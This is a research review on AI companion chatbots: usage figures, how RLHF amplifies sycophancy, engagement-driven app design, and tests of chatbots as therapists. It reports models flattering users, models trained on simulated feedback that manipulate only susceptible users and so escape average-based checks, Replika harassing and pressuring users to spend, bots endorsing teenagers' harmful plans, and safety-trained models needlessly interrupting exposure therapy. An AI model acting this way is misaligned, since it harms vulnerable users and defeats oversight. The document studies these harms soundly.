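# Risks of AI companions in mental health, social connection, persuasion and the development of young people

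## What AI companions are, who uses them and what the evidence can show

An AI companion is a chatbot marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or Character.AI. The user picks or invents a character and talks with it by text or voice. The character answers at any hour and usually has some record of earlier conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Some companions now have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises research on AI risks for policymakers.

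People also get companionship from products not sold for that purpose. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter to a divorce solicitor may go on to talk to it about the divorce. The wider term "companion use" covers using any chatbot, general or specialised, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Critics fear that the design of these systems can damage users' mental health, crowd out their relationships with other people, expose them to manipulation and interfere with young people's development.

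The two terms need to be kept separate because most companion use happens outside companion apps. A study of Replika users therefore describes a small and unusual group, and a law that covers only products marketed as companions misses most of the people it is meant to protect. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, argues that policy should not distinguish between companion apps and general assistants at all, since the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that both can share. That is a reasonable position for a legislator, but the difference still matters when reading research. The five apps in *Playing Games with My Heart* had game-like rewards and erotic content, so findings about them may not hold for a general assistant.

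### How many adults do this

The most reliable American figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, while about a tenth or fewer use Character.AI. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS gives a figure of 14%, apparently by adding the two, which would count some people twice. One in five adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49.

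In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked a broader question of a census-matched sample of 2,028 adults. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The gap between Pew's 10% and AISI's 33% is probably partly due to wording, because "social interaction" includes a lot of idle chat. The weekly and daily figures are more relevant than the yearly one to most of the harms at issue.

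Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report that 68% of the people in the same British sample who described any such use had turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% to AI built for companionship. General-purpose AI was also the more common choice among people who would say they have a companion. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI for social purposes, for an average of about five and a half hours a week. When asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% a dedicated app. The participants in this survey were volunteers, so the percentages do not describe the population.

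*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 20% of 2,002 adults had tried an AI companion, far more than the AISI result of 5% of a third of adults, or less than 2%. The 20% is best read as an upper limit. It counts anyone who had ever used a companion, and nearly a third of those people had done so only once or twice. Participants also came from an online panel in which 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally in an Ipsos survey for the BBC.

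Asking people their main reason for using chatbots, by contrast, undercounts companionship use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares survey answers with chat histories that participants donated. In the survey, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 47.8% of the others had at least one conversation that looked like companionship.

### How a language model becomes a companion

Nearly all current chatbots use a language model, a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers build the model by running vast amounts of text through a network of numerical connections, called weights. When the network predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. After enough adjustments, the weights capture grammar, facts, and the ways people comfort,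 flirt and argue in writing. Further training enables the model to hold a conversation, and can also reward replies that keep people engaged. Nobody writes the replies in advance, and even the developers cannot predict exactly what the model will produce.

The model on its own keeps no record of the user from one message to the next. Each time a message arrives, the app assembles a document and the model continues it. The document begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the user does not normally see. In a companion app, the system prompt contains a persona with a name, an age, a history, a way of talking and a relationship to the user. The app then adds stored memory, which is notes saved from earlier conversations, such as a sister's name or the date of an operation. The current conversation comes last.

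Suppose the text given to the model describes a woman of 26 who has been looking forward all day to hearing from the user, and includes notes that mention an operation. The most likely continuation is a warm message that fits this description, and it may well mention the operation. The user sees affection and memory in the message, but the model can produce it just by predicting how the text continues.

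General chatbots have the same features. Many offer stored memory, and a user can type in a persona, so the boundary between the two kinds of product is blurred. It is also shifting. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, meaning humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The same team tested memory separately and found that access to past chats made no difference to how likeable or engaging people rated the model over four weeks.

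### Why mistakes here are hard to see

People tell these systems private things. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and they gave high ratings even to versions the team had made cold and formal.

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice have little to check the replies against. They can test a recipe by cooking it, but someone who asks whether to forgive a brother may never find out if the advice was good. A reply can feel understanding and still be poor advice. Even so, Enock and Margetts report that 38% of British adults trust chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, well below the 63% to 71% who trust them on topics such as health, law and elections.

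Some harms from AI companions build up over months, such as seeing friends less often or sleeping badly because conversations run late. A safety check that examines replies one at a time can miss these harms because no single message need be objectionable.

### What the research consists of, and what it can establish

In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026), Diel, Torous and colleagues searched five databases, found 3,137 articles and sorted the 119 they kept into five groups. A scoping review maps a field without grading the quality of each study.

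| Group in the review by Diel and colleagues | Papers | Commonest designs |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual work on harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary, no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Simulated-user tests (18), interviews (5) |
| Cognitive overreliance (handing thinking tasks to a chatbot) | 15 | Correlational studies (5), interviews (4), experiments (3) |
| AI dependence | 36 | One-off correlational studies (19), interviews (6) |
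| "AI psychosis" (delusions connected with chatbot use) | 7 | Conceptual papers (6), simulated-user test (1) |

Of the 119 papers, 40 are conceptual, and most of the rest either test chatbots on invented users or question real users once. These counts are approximate because some papers have more than one design label. The experiments are concentrated in the group on cognitive overreliance, so the best causal evidence in the review concerns essays and memory tasks more than companionship.

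Simulated-user tests are the main method in research on mental health support. Researchers write messages as an invented person, often one in crisis, send them to a chatbot and grade the replies against clinical standards. The method is quick, repeatable and puts nobody at risk. It can prove that a given model produces a dangerous reply, but it cannot show whether a real person would act on that reply or ignore it. Diel and colleagues point out that the tests tend to begin with an empty chat, whereas real users have a long chat history and replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Results apply only to the version of the model tested, and companies replace their models every few months.

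Surveys can measure how common something is if the sample resembles the population. They can also show correlations, but a survey conducted only once cannot establish what caused them. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out a chatbot. Opinion polls are even weaker evidence of chatbots' effects because they measure what people believe those effects are. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 39% of adults say chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% say they do more to help. Among those under 30, the group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, 49% say they do more to hurt.

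A panel study questions the same people repeatedly and so shows what came first. Diel and colleagues cite one that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This counts against the view that chatbots cause the anxiety and depression, though a third factor, such as conflict at home, could still cause both the distress and the dependence.

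Random assignment deals with that difficulty because chance decides who gets what. Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that ranged from cold to intensely warm. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, which is all a one-day experiment would have measured, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at ending the conversations had grown faster among people with the warmer versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

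Diel and colleagues write that they identified no randomised trials, but they cite one with 981 participants. In that trial, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. This second result is a correlation, even though it comes from a trial, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot.

Trials can miss rare but severe harms. If a trial of 2,028 people recorded no cases of psychosis, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or about one person in 680, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of participants). Among ten million users of a companion, that would be nearly 15,000 people. Ethics committees also require researchers to protect participants, which makes the worst outcomes less likely in a study than outside it.

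Evidence of rare and severe harm comes mainly from individual cases. A clinician's case report provides a medical history and a trained observer's account. It can show that something happens, but not how often or whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. Lawsuits are less independent sources, though they sometimes provide more documents. The complaint states what the plaintiff hopes to prove. Any chat logs attached to it are good evidence of what the system wrote, but lawyers choose which passages to quote. The claim that those messages caused a death remains an allegation until a court has tested it.

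Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts and on research published before December 2025, call the evidence on the psychological effects of companions early and mixed. Some of the studies they cite link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or find no measurable effect. They see "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". They also say that systematic studies are lacking and that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems, so the lack of clear evidence does not show that chatbots are safe. Diel and colleagues left papers on benefits out of their review by design, so it cannot show whether benefits outweigh harms. They judged in August 2026 that the causal link between chatbot use and harms often remains unclear.

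## How training and product design make companions agreeable and hard to leave

A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a sad message kindly, rudely or with a list of unrelated facts. Companies train it further to give replies that people like. This training tends to produce sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Companies then build an app around the model that gives users reasons to come back. The app can add a human-like character, rewards and reminders, which make it harder to leave.

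### From human ratings to a tuned chatbot

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company has the model write two replies to the same message, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the company trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each reply a score, r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

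P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose a user writes that she has stopped speaking to her sister over a forgotten birthday. The chatbot could tell her she was right to protect herself (reply A), or sympathise but suggest asking her sister what happened (reply B). If raters mildly prefer the validating reply, choosing it 60% of the time, the formula implies a reward gap of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

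Next, the company adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores. It also applies a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model that pursues the score alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The best possible compromise between score and penalty has an exact form:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(r/b)

The number b sets the strength of the penalty, so a small b lets training push the model hard towards high scores. Dividing the gap of 0.405 by b = 0.1 gives 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 58. A model that began by giving each reply half the time now gives the validating reply about 58 times as often as the other, or about 98% of the time.

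| Value of b | How often the tuned model validates, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At b = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. Harder tuning, meaning a lower b, turns a modest majority among raters into near unanimity in the chatbot's replies. Even if only 52% of raters preferred validation, a model tuned at b = 0.1 would validate the user 69% of the time. Real models have a vast number of possible replies, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any product.

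Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies. Tuning increases it when agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones, with the highest scores given extra weight in the average. A few agreeing replies with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if correcting replies score better overall. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

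How often a tuned model agrees with false claims also depends on how often it did so before tuning. With the numbers above, a model that validated them 5% of the time would end up at 75%, but one that began at 0.01% would stay below 1%. This probably makes personal advice more vulnerable than plain facts, because a model may be almost certain that the Earth is round but is much less certain who is to blame for a family quarrel.

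Raters also judge replies quickly and never learn what happened to the sister. Their ratings probably measure the appeal of warmth near its peak, since most of that appeal wore off during the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### When the feedback comes from users

A company can use its customers' behaviour in place of paid raters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early version of this approach at Chai Research, which runs a companion app. The company trained a reward model on automatically collected signs of engagement in users' chats. The app then used GPT-J, a small language model by current standards, to produce several candidate replies to each message, and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The goal was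 longer conversations, whether or not they benefited users.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that generating several replies and picking the one a scorer rates highest amplifies sycophancy in much the same way as tuning. If a model agrees with the user half the time and the scorer always rates agreement higher, picking the best of four replies produces an agreeing one about 94% of the time.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In its published account, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy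 in check. Standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The explanation fits the mathematics, but it is the company's own, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to check it.

Training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate only the users who are susceptible to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained small models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment used simulated users and models that are now long out of date, and it doesn't show whether any product on sale does this. It does suggest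 that a company could miss such manipulation if it looked only at averages over all users or a random sample of chats.

### Training for warmth

A model can also become sycophantic without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, telling it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions.

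The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages.)

The gap grew in situations typical of companion use. When users expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when they also made an emotional remark. In the paper's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. But expressions of closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points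 when users expressed admiration or deference.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth itself caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not notice the increase in errors. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only slightly, to 7 points.

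Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than retraining it, and a small companion company may only write a warm persona into the system prompt. All five models date from 2024, and large companies may use more elaborate training that avoids the trade-off. The test questions had clear right answers, unlike most questions about love and family. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, but leave open whether this would preserve both qualities.

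### Human-like characters and memory

People readily see minds in things that have none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this habit from anthropomorphic design, where developers deliberately add human-like cues such as a name, a face, a voice or talk of feelings. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, convinced some users that it understood them, though it worked largely by turning their statements back into questions. Language models give a far more convincing impression of understanding, and people who know they are software may still respond to them as they would to a person.

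The five companion apps tested in *Playing Games with My Heart* in November 2025 used such cues heavily. The researchers recorded 171 examples, from 18 in Linky to 58 in Paradot. Characters proposed going out for coffee, described emotions or hunger, and tended to profess a bond with the user very soon after the first messages. Replika offers a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem to prompt the user to disclose more. Paradot gives characters a job and a city. These features make it easier to imagine that the character has a life of its own and is waiting for the user.

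Stored memory strengthens the impression and probably also makes the companion harder to leave. A user who has spent a year telling one companion about her work, her divorce and her mother's illness would have to start again with another. JCOTS warns that such detailed records also let a chatbot adapt its tone and content to an individual's psychology.

Some apps also sell memory. One Paradot tester learned that the app was creating memories, clicked to see them and was offered an upgrade. Other apps make misleading claims about their characters' abilities, such as "infinite" memory. It is less certain whether memory deepens attachment, because it had no effect on likeability or engagement in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

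### Unpredictable rewards, streaks and prompts to continue

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same message can bring a dull reply one evening and a touching one the next. JCOTS compares the effect on users to that of playing a game. Research on gambling and animal learning finds that people and animals keep trying for longer when rewards arrive unpredictably, which is why the varying replies are a worry. Some apps also add chance on purpose. Linky has slot-machine mini-games and lets users spend in-app currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others.

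Streaks and daily bonuses make users lose out if they skip a day. Replika, Linky and Paradot all give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts the bonus on its subscription screen, so a user who collects it every day is likely to see the subscription offer each time. The same three apps have levels that track the "relationship" with a character. Reaching a new level can unlock features such as greater "intimacy", so users earn closeness by using the app more.

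A chatbot may prompt the user to continue by ending its message with a question, a suggestion or a teaser about what it could say next. An app may send a notification that looks like a message from the character, express worry after an absence, or plead with a user who says goodbye. JCOTS points out that follow-up questions can also be useful, because they help people learn what a chatbot can do and find information they would not have thought to ask for.

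The best evidence on how common these features are comes from Brigham, Qin and Kohno's *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (2026). Their searches of the Apple and Google stores in October 2025 found 489 companion apps. In December, one researcher tested 30 of them, from opening the app to deleting the account. These were the ten apps with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remaining apps.

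| Feature in the audit by Brigham and colleagues | Apps out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Photorealistic human characters | 22 |
| Paid upgrades to chat, such as unlimited messages | 19 |
| Levels that users reach through activity | 12 |
| Dating-app feed, where swiping right starts a match or chat | 8 |
| In-app currency for watching advertisements | 6 |
| In-app currency for time spent in the app | 3 |
| Notice that the content comes from AI, visible at some point | 14 |
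| Notice that stays visible throughout the chat | 2 |

One app, Anna AI Sweetheart, gave users a "gem" for every five minutes they spent in it. Levels appeared in seven of the ten most popular apps but only five of the other twenty. Levels may attract users, or bigger companies may have more staff to build them. The sample favours popular apps, so the counts do not represent all 489. Some counts may also be too low, since the researchers bought no subscriptions and followed a script of only nine messages.

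The audit also found two kinds of product. In 16 of the apps, users could publish characters for others to talk to, and the result was often closer to interactive fiction. Another 13 focused on one or a few companions, often called girlfriends or boyfriends. Brigham and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to disclose sensitive information to this second kind. Those disclosures can also become training data, since the policies of nine apps stated explicitly that user content would train AI models.

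In both app studies, researchers worked through the apps, which shows what a design encourages but not how it affects users. Brigham and colleagues therefore describe human-like design and engagement features as "potential" dark patterns. A dark pattern is a design that benefits the company at the user's expense. Trials that vary a companion's behaviour provide better evidence of effects, but they rarely isolate one feature, such as a streak.

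### Harmful behaviour in users' own chats

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined what the AI companion Replika had written to its users. They collected 35,390 excerpts and posts by 10,149 users from a Reddit forum, covering March 2017 to March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand to develop a taxonomy, and GPT-4o classified the rest. The table shows the harmful cases by category.

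| Category in the taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues | Share of harmful cases | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated violence, encouragement of crime |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing feelings, control, manipulation, "infidelity" |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False facts, false claims about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudiced statements |
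| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or trivialising either |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it watches the user or has access to private data |

These are shares of the harmful cases, not of all conversations. GPT-4o classed 29.3% of the whole collection as harmful, but researchers who coded by hand found harm in 454 of 2,000 excerpts (22.7%), so GPT-4o may have overcounted. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common harm is in ordinary use, because people post the exchanges that delighted or upset them. The excerpts also come from software much cruder than today's companions.

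The categories are still useful, partly because many of the cases don't involve excessive agreement. In 13.2% of harmful cases, the companion dismissed the user's feelings. For example, when one user mentioned that her daughter had been bullied, Replika changed the subject to the working week. Training for agreeableness might even have reduced such failures.

Zhang and colleagues also sort cases by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a "perpetrator" if it starts the behaviour and carries it out, as with an insult, and an "instigator" if it encourages the user to do something harmful. If the user starts it, a chatbot that actively helps is a "facilitator", and one that approves or fails to object is an "enabler". Sycophancy mostly falls in the last category, as when Replika affirmed users' contempt for themselves or their praise of Nazis.

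Control made up 6.2% of harmful cases and manipulation 3.5%, and some of these cases pushed users to spend more time or money on the app. Replika told one user to leave work early to spend more time with it. In another exchange, the character asked for a necklace that the user did not have enough coins to buy.

### How companions make money

Every message a language model generates costs money, so a company needs income from users or advertisers. Many companions are free at first. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025), a think-tank report, describes how companies reserve extra features, such as intimate and sexual conversation, for people who pay. A user may therefore already be attached to a character when the price appears. Some companies also use the relationship to sell paid versions. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and EVA AI Girlfriend presents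 advertisements for its premium version as messages from the companion.

How a company charges for a companion affects what it has reason to encourage. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a four-hour conversation and has to pay for the computing. It gains when users renew, so it has more reason to encourage attachment than to maximise hours. In-app currency and message limits tie income more closely to use. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that resist being left, reported such limits, which the paper describes as one way platforms are learning to make money from interaction. A user who reaches the limit during an intimate conversation has to pay or wait.

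Advertising gives companies the most direct reason to increase use. HiWaifu showed testers an unskippable full-screen video ad every time they opened a chat. The potential audience is large. In July 2026, the trade publication PPC Land reported that Deepsee.io, which rates the quality of advertising space, had counted 1,464 AI character and companion apps on Google Play, with about 610 million downloads in total. Deepsee.io labels such apps high-risk for advertisers, so some brands may stay away.

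Income varies enormously among companion apps. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* cites an estimate that Linky's developers took in $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a man who runs a chatbot platform called Seewa AI by himself, with nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in recurring revenue. A business that small has a strong incentive to seek more engagement but can't afford a safety team.

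### Whether warmth is a fault, and whether harm needs intent

Many people use companions for their warmth, and it can help them. Some find it easier to reflect on their lives with a chatbot because they expect less judgement from it. JCOTS cites a study in which people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of human experts. It also cites studies, mostly with small samples, that found less loneliness, depression or anxiety over days or weeks. Brigham and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, where 25.4% of posts reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm. Members of such a forum are likely to be the most satisfied users, but their reports are still some evidence of benefit.

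A companion can provide these benefits without sycophancy, just as a friend can be kind and still disagree. The warmth experiment shows only that one common way of training models to be kind tends to make them disagree less. Similarly, human-like features such as a voice and a name may make a companion more comforting, but it is harder to see how a user benefits from a character that claims to have missed her.

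JCOTS accepts that design features can cause harm without anyone intending it. For example, the GPT-4o update could produce a flattering model without anyone at OpenAI wanting one, because a slight preference for flattery in the feedback, strongly reinforced in training, would be enough. But JCOTS also quotes *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), which points out that a chatbot's outputs are "not incidental". Companies choose the training data, the tuning goals and the system prompt, and they choose features such as streaks and paywalls even more directly.

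Deciding which choices are unfair is harder. *Playing Games with My Heart* counts a design as a dark pattern if it works against the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. Its researchers still disagreed about some cases, such as rewards for inviting friends, features that users unlock at higher levels, and characters thanking users after a purchase, as ordinary shops also do.

A company's intent matters more once it knows about a problem. Replika offered erotic role-play to adult subscribers. But users who saw it only as a friend, including some who were underage, reported that it kept making sexual advances after they refused. According to Zhang and colleagues, the outrage led the company to shut the feature down in early 2023. A month later, the company restored the feature for selected users.

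## Everyday emotional support: where reassurance differs from treatment

Many people who tell a chatbot about a bad day want comfort, and a warm reply may be all they need. Someone with depression or an anxiety disorder usually needs more. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) identifies 17 common features of good care in ten documents that guide or train therapists in the United States and Britain. These include empathy and a trusting relationship, but also several tasks that go well beyond comforting someone.

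One of these is testing distorted beliefs. If a client is sure that her colleagues despise her, a therapist may ask what evidence she has seen against this, then suggest that she invite one of them to lunch and see what happens. The lunch also counters avoidance, which brings short-term relief but leaves the fear as strong as before. A therapist should decline to support a harmful plan, even if this upsets the client. Over time, the therapist should also notice if the client stops sleeping or taking her medication, and refer her to a doctor or hospital if she gets worse. A chatbot that knows only what the user types can do little of this. Most of the treatment manuals come from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which clients learn to test their thoughts and change their habits, so therapists from other traditions might draw up a somewhat different list.

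### How a soothing answer can keep a fear going

A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive fears drive repeated rituals, might feel a bump on the drive home and fear that he has hit a cyclist. He asks a chatbot whether he would have noticed. It replies that he almost certainly would have, and that the bump was probably a pothole. His anxiety drops within seconds. Twenty minutes later he remembers that he had music on, so he asks again, mentioning it. The new answer addresses the music, and he feels better until he remembers that it was also raining.

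Those answers may all be true, but the relief they bring rewards him for asking. That makes him more likely to ask again, and he never finds out that he could have coped without an answer.

Exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, asks the patient to face the doubt without seeking reassurance. A therapist might have him drive the same route and then neither check the road nor ask anyone about it. He expects the doubt to become unbearable, but it doesn't. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains that, on current theory, exposure builds a competing association with safety rather than erasing the old fear, and the patient learns most from the difference between what he predicted and what happened. An answer that ends the uncertainty early can prevent that learning.

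Relatives give this kind of reassurance too. When they take part in a patient's rituals, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. But relatives get tired of the question, and a therapist can ask them to stop answering it. A chatbot replies at once however often it is asked, usually sounds certain and fits its answer to the exact worry. A sycophantic model may do more harm by agreeing with the fear and listing ways the accident could have happened.

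A better reply would acknowledge how anxious he is, point out that he has asked before and decline to give another verdict. The chatbot would first have to recognise the question as part of an illness, which it cannot do from one message. A driver without OCD who asks the same thing once should get a direct answer.

Zaboski and colleagues call this a hypothesis. No study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens what patients learn from exposure, so they reason by analogy with reassurance from relatives. They also expect a model that hedges more to do less harm.

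The nearest thing to a clinical observation is Armstrong's (2026) case report, *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*. The patient, "Hailey", was in her mid-20s and had generalised anxiety disorder and depression, not OCD. When life was uncertain, she asked ChatGPT several times a day about worries such as whether a new partner was losing interest, whether she would get into graduate school and whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together. The answers made her more confident for a while, but over two years she came to trust her own judgement less. She knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its replies, and then asked it, "Are you just saying that?" The case shows that a user can know about sycophancy and still find the reassurance hard to give up, but a single case cannot show that ChatGPT caused the loss of confidence.

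### Tests of chatbots acting as therapists

Moore and colleagues then tested whether models could meet the standards in the guidelines. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thinking, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. The researchers gave the models detailed instructions based on the guidelines, which greatly improved their replies. Even so, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. They did worst with delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model scored about 45%. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy replied appropriately to about half of the messages, though the team sent each message to each bot only once.

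A second experiment measured stigma by asking models to read descriptions of fictional people and answer questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Most models gave them more often about people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than about people with depression, and none gave them about people with ordinary troubles. Moore and colleagues concede that a model's survey answers may not predict how it treats a client. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

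In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether bots would oppose a troubled teenager's bad ideas. He played three such teenagers in conversations with ten bots: two general chatbots, two companions, two therapist characters on a role-play platform and four products marketed as therapeutic support. Each teenager asked the bot to endorse two proposals that any competent clinician would probably oppose.

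| Proposal in the study by Clark | Bots endorsing it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A depressed girl of 15 will stay in her room for a month without human contact | 9 |
| A boy of 16 in a manic episode will drop out of school | 4 |
| The depressed girl makes a veiled reference to suicide | 3 |
| A boy of 14 will date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| The boy of 14 will take a knife to school | 1 |
| The boy with mania will try cocaine | 0 |

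Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60 in the text, or 32%, but both of his tables add up to 20. Nearly half of the endorsements were for the girl's plan to stay in her room. The bots endorsed 11 of the other 50 proposals, or 22%.

That plan shows how a comforting reply can miss a danger. Isolation was part of her illness, and she had already stopped her medication and therapy. But a month of rest can sound like self-care, and bots praised the idea as "mature" and "bold". Cocaine and knives are easier to recognise as dangerous from the words alone, which may explain why the bots handled them better.

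The two companions, Nomi and Replika, endorsed five and three of the six proposals respectively, while ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each. Several bots objected at first but gave way when Clark pressed them. He chose the bots, played the teenagers, praised the bots for being supportive and scored the replies himself, and he had no human therapists for comparison. The 32% is therefore a poor guide to how often bots endorse such proposals in real conversations, but the study does show that some did so under little pressure.

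Newer models have a different weakness, which is that they can interrupt treatment to reassure the patient. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, the patient describes the traumatic memory aloud and stays with the distress until it becomes easier to bear. Three of the models often interrupted the exercise to tell patients to breathe slowly or feel their feet on the floor, and they recommended crisis lines when there was no crisis. The phrase "you are safe" appeared in 34% to 42% of replies from three of the four models, including the one that did best overall.

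In the 175 scenarios where a patient showed signs of getting worse, all four models scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for acknowledging distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 0.90 for replying as a therapist following the treatment would, while the other three scored between 0.48 and 0.62, a difference that a test of empathy alone would not have shown.

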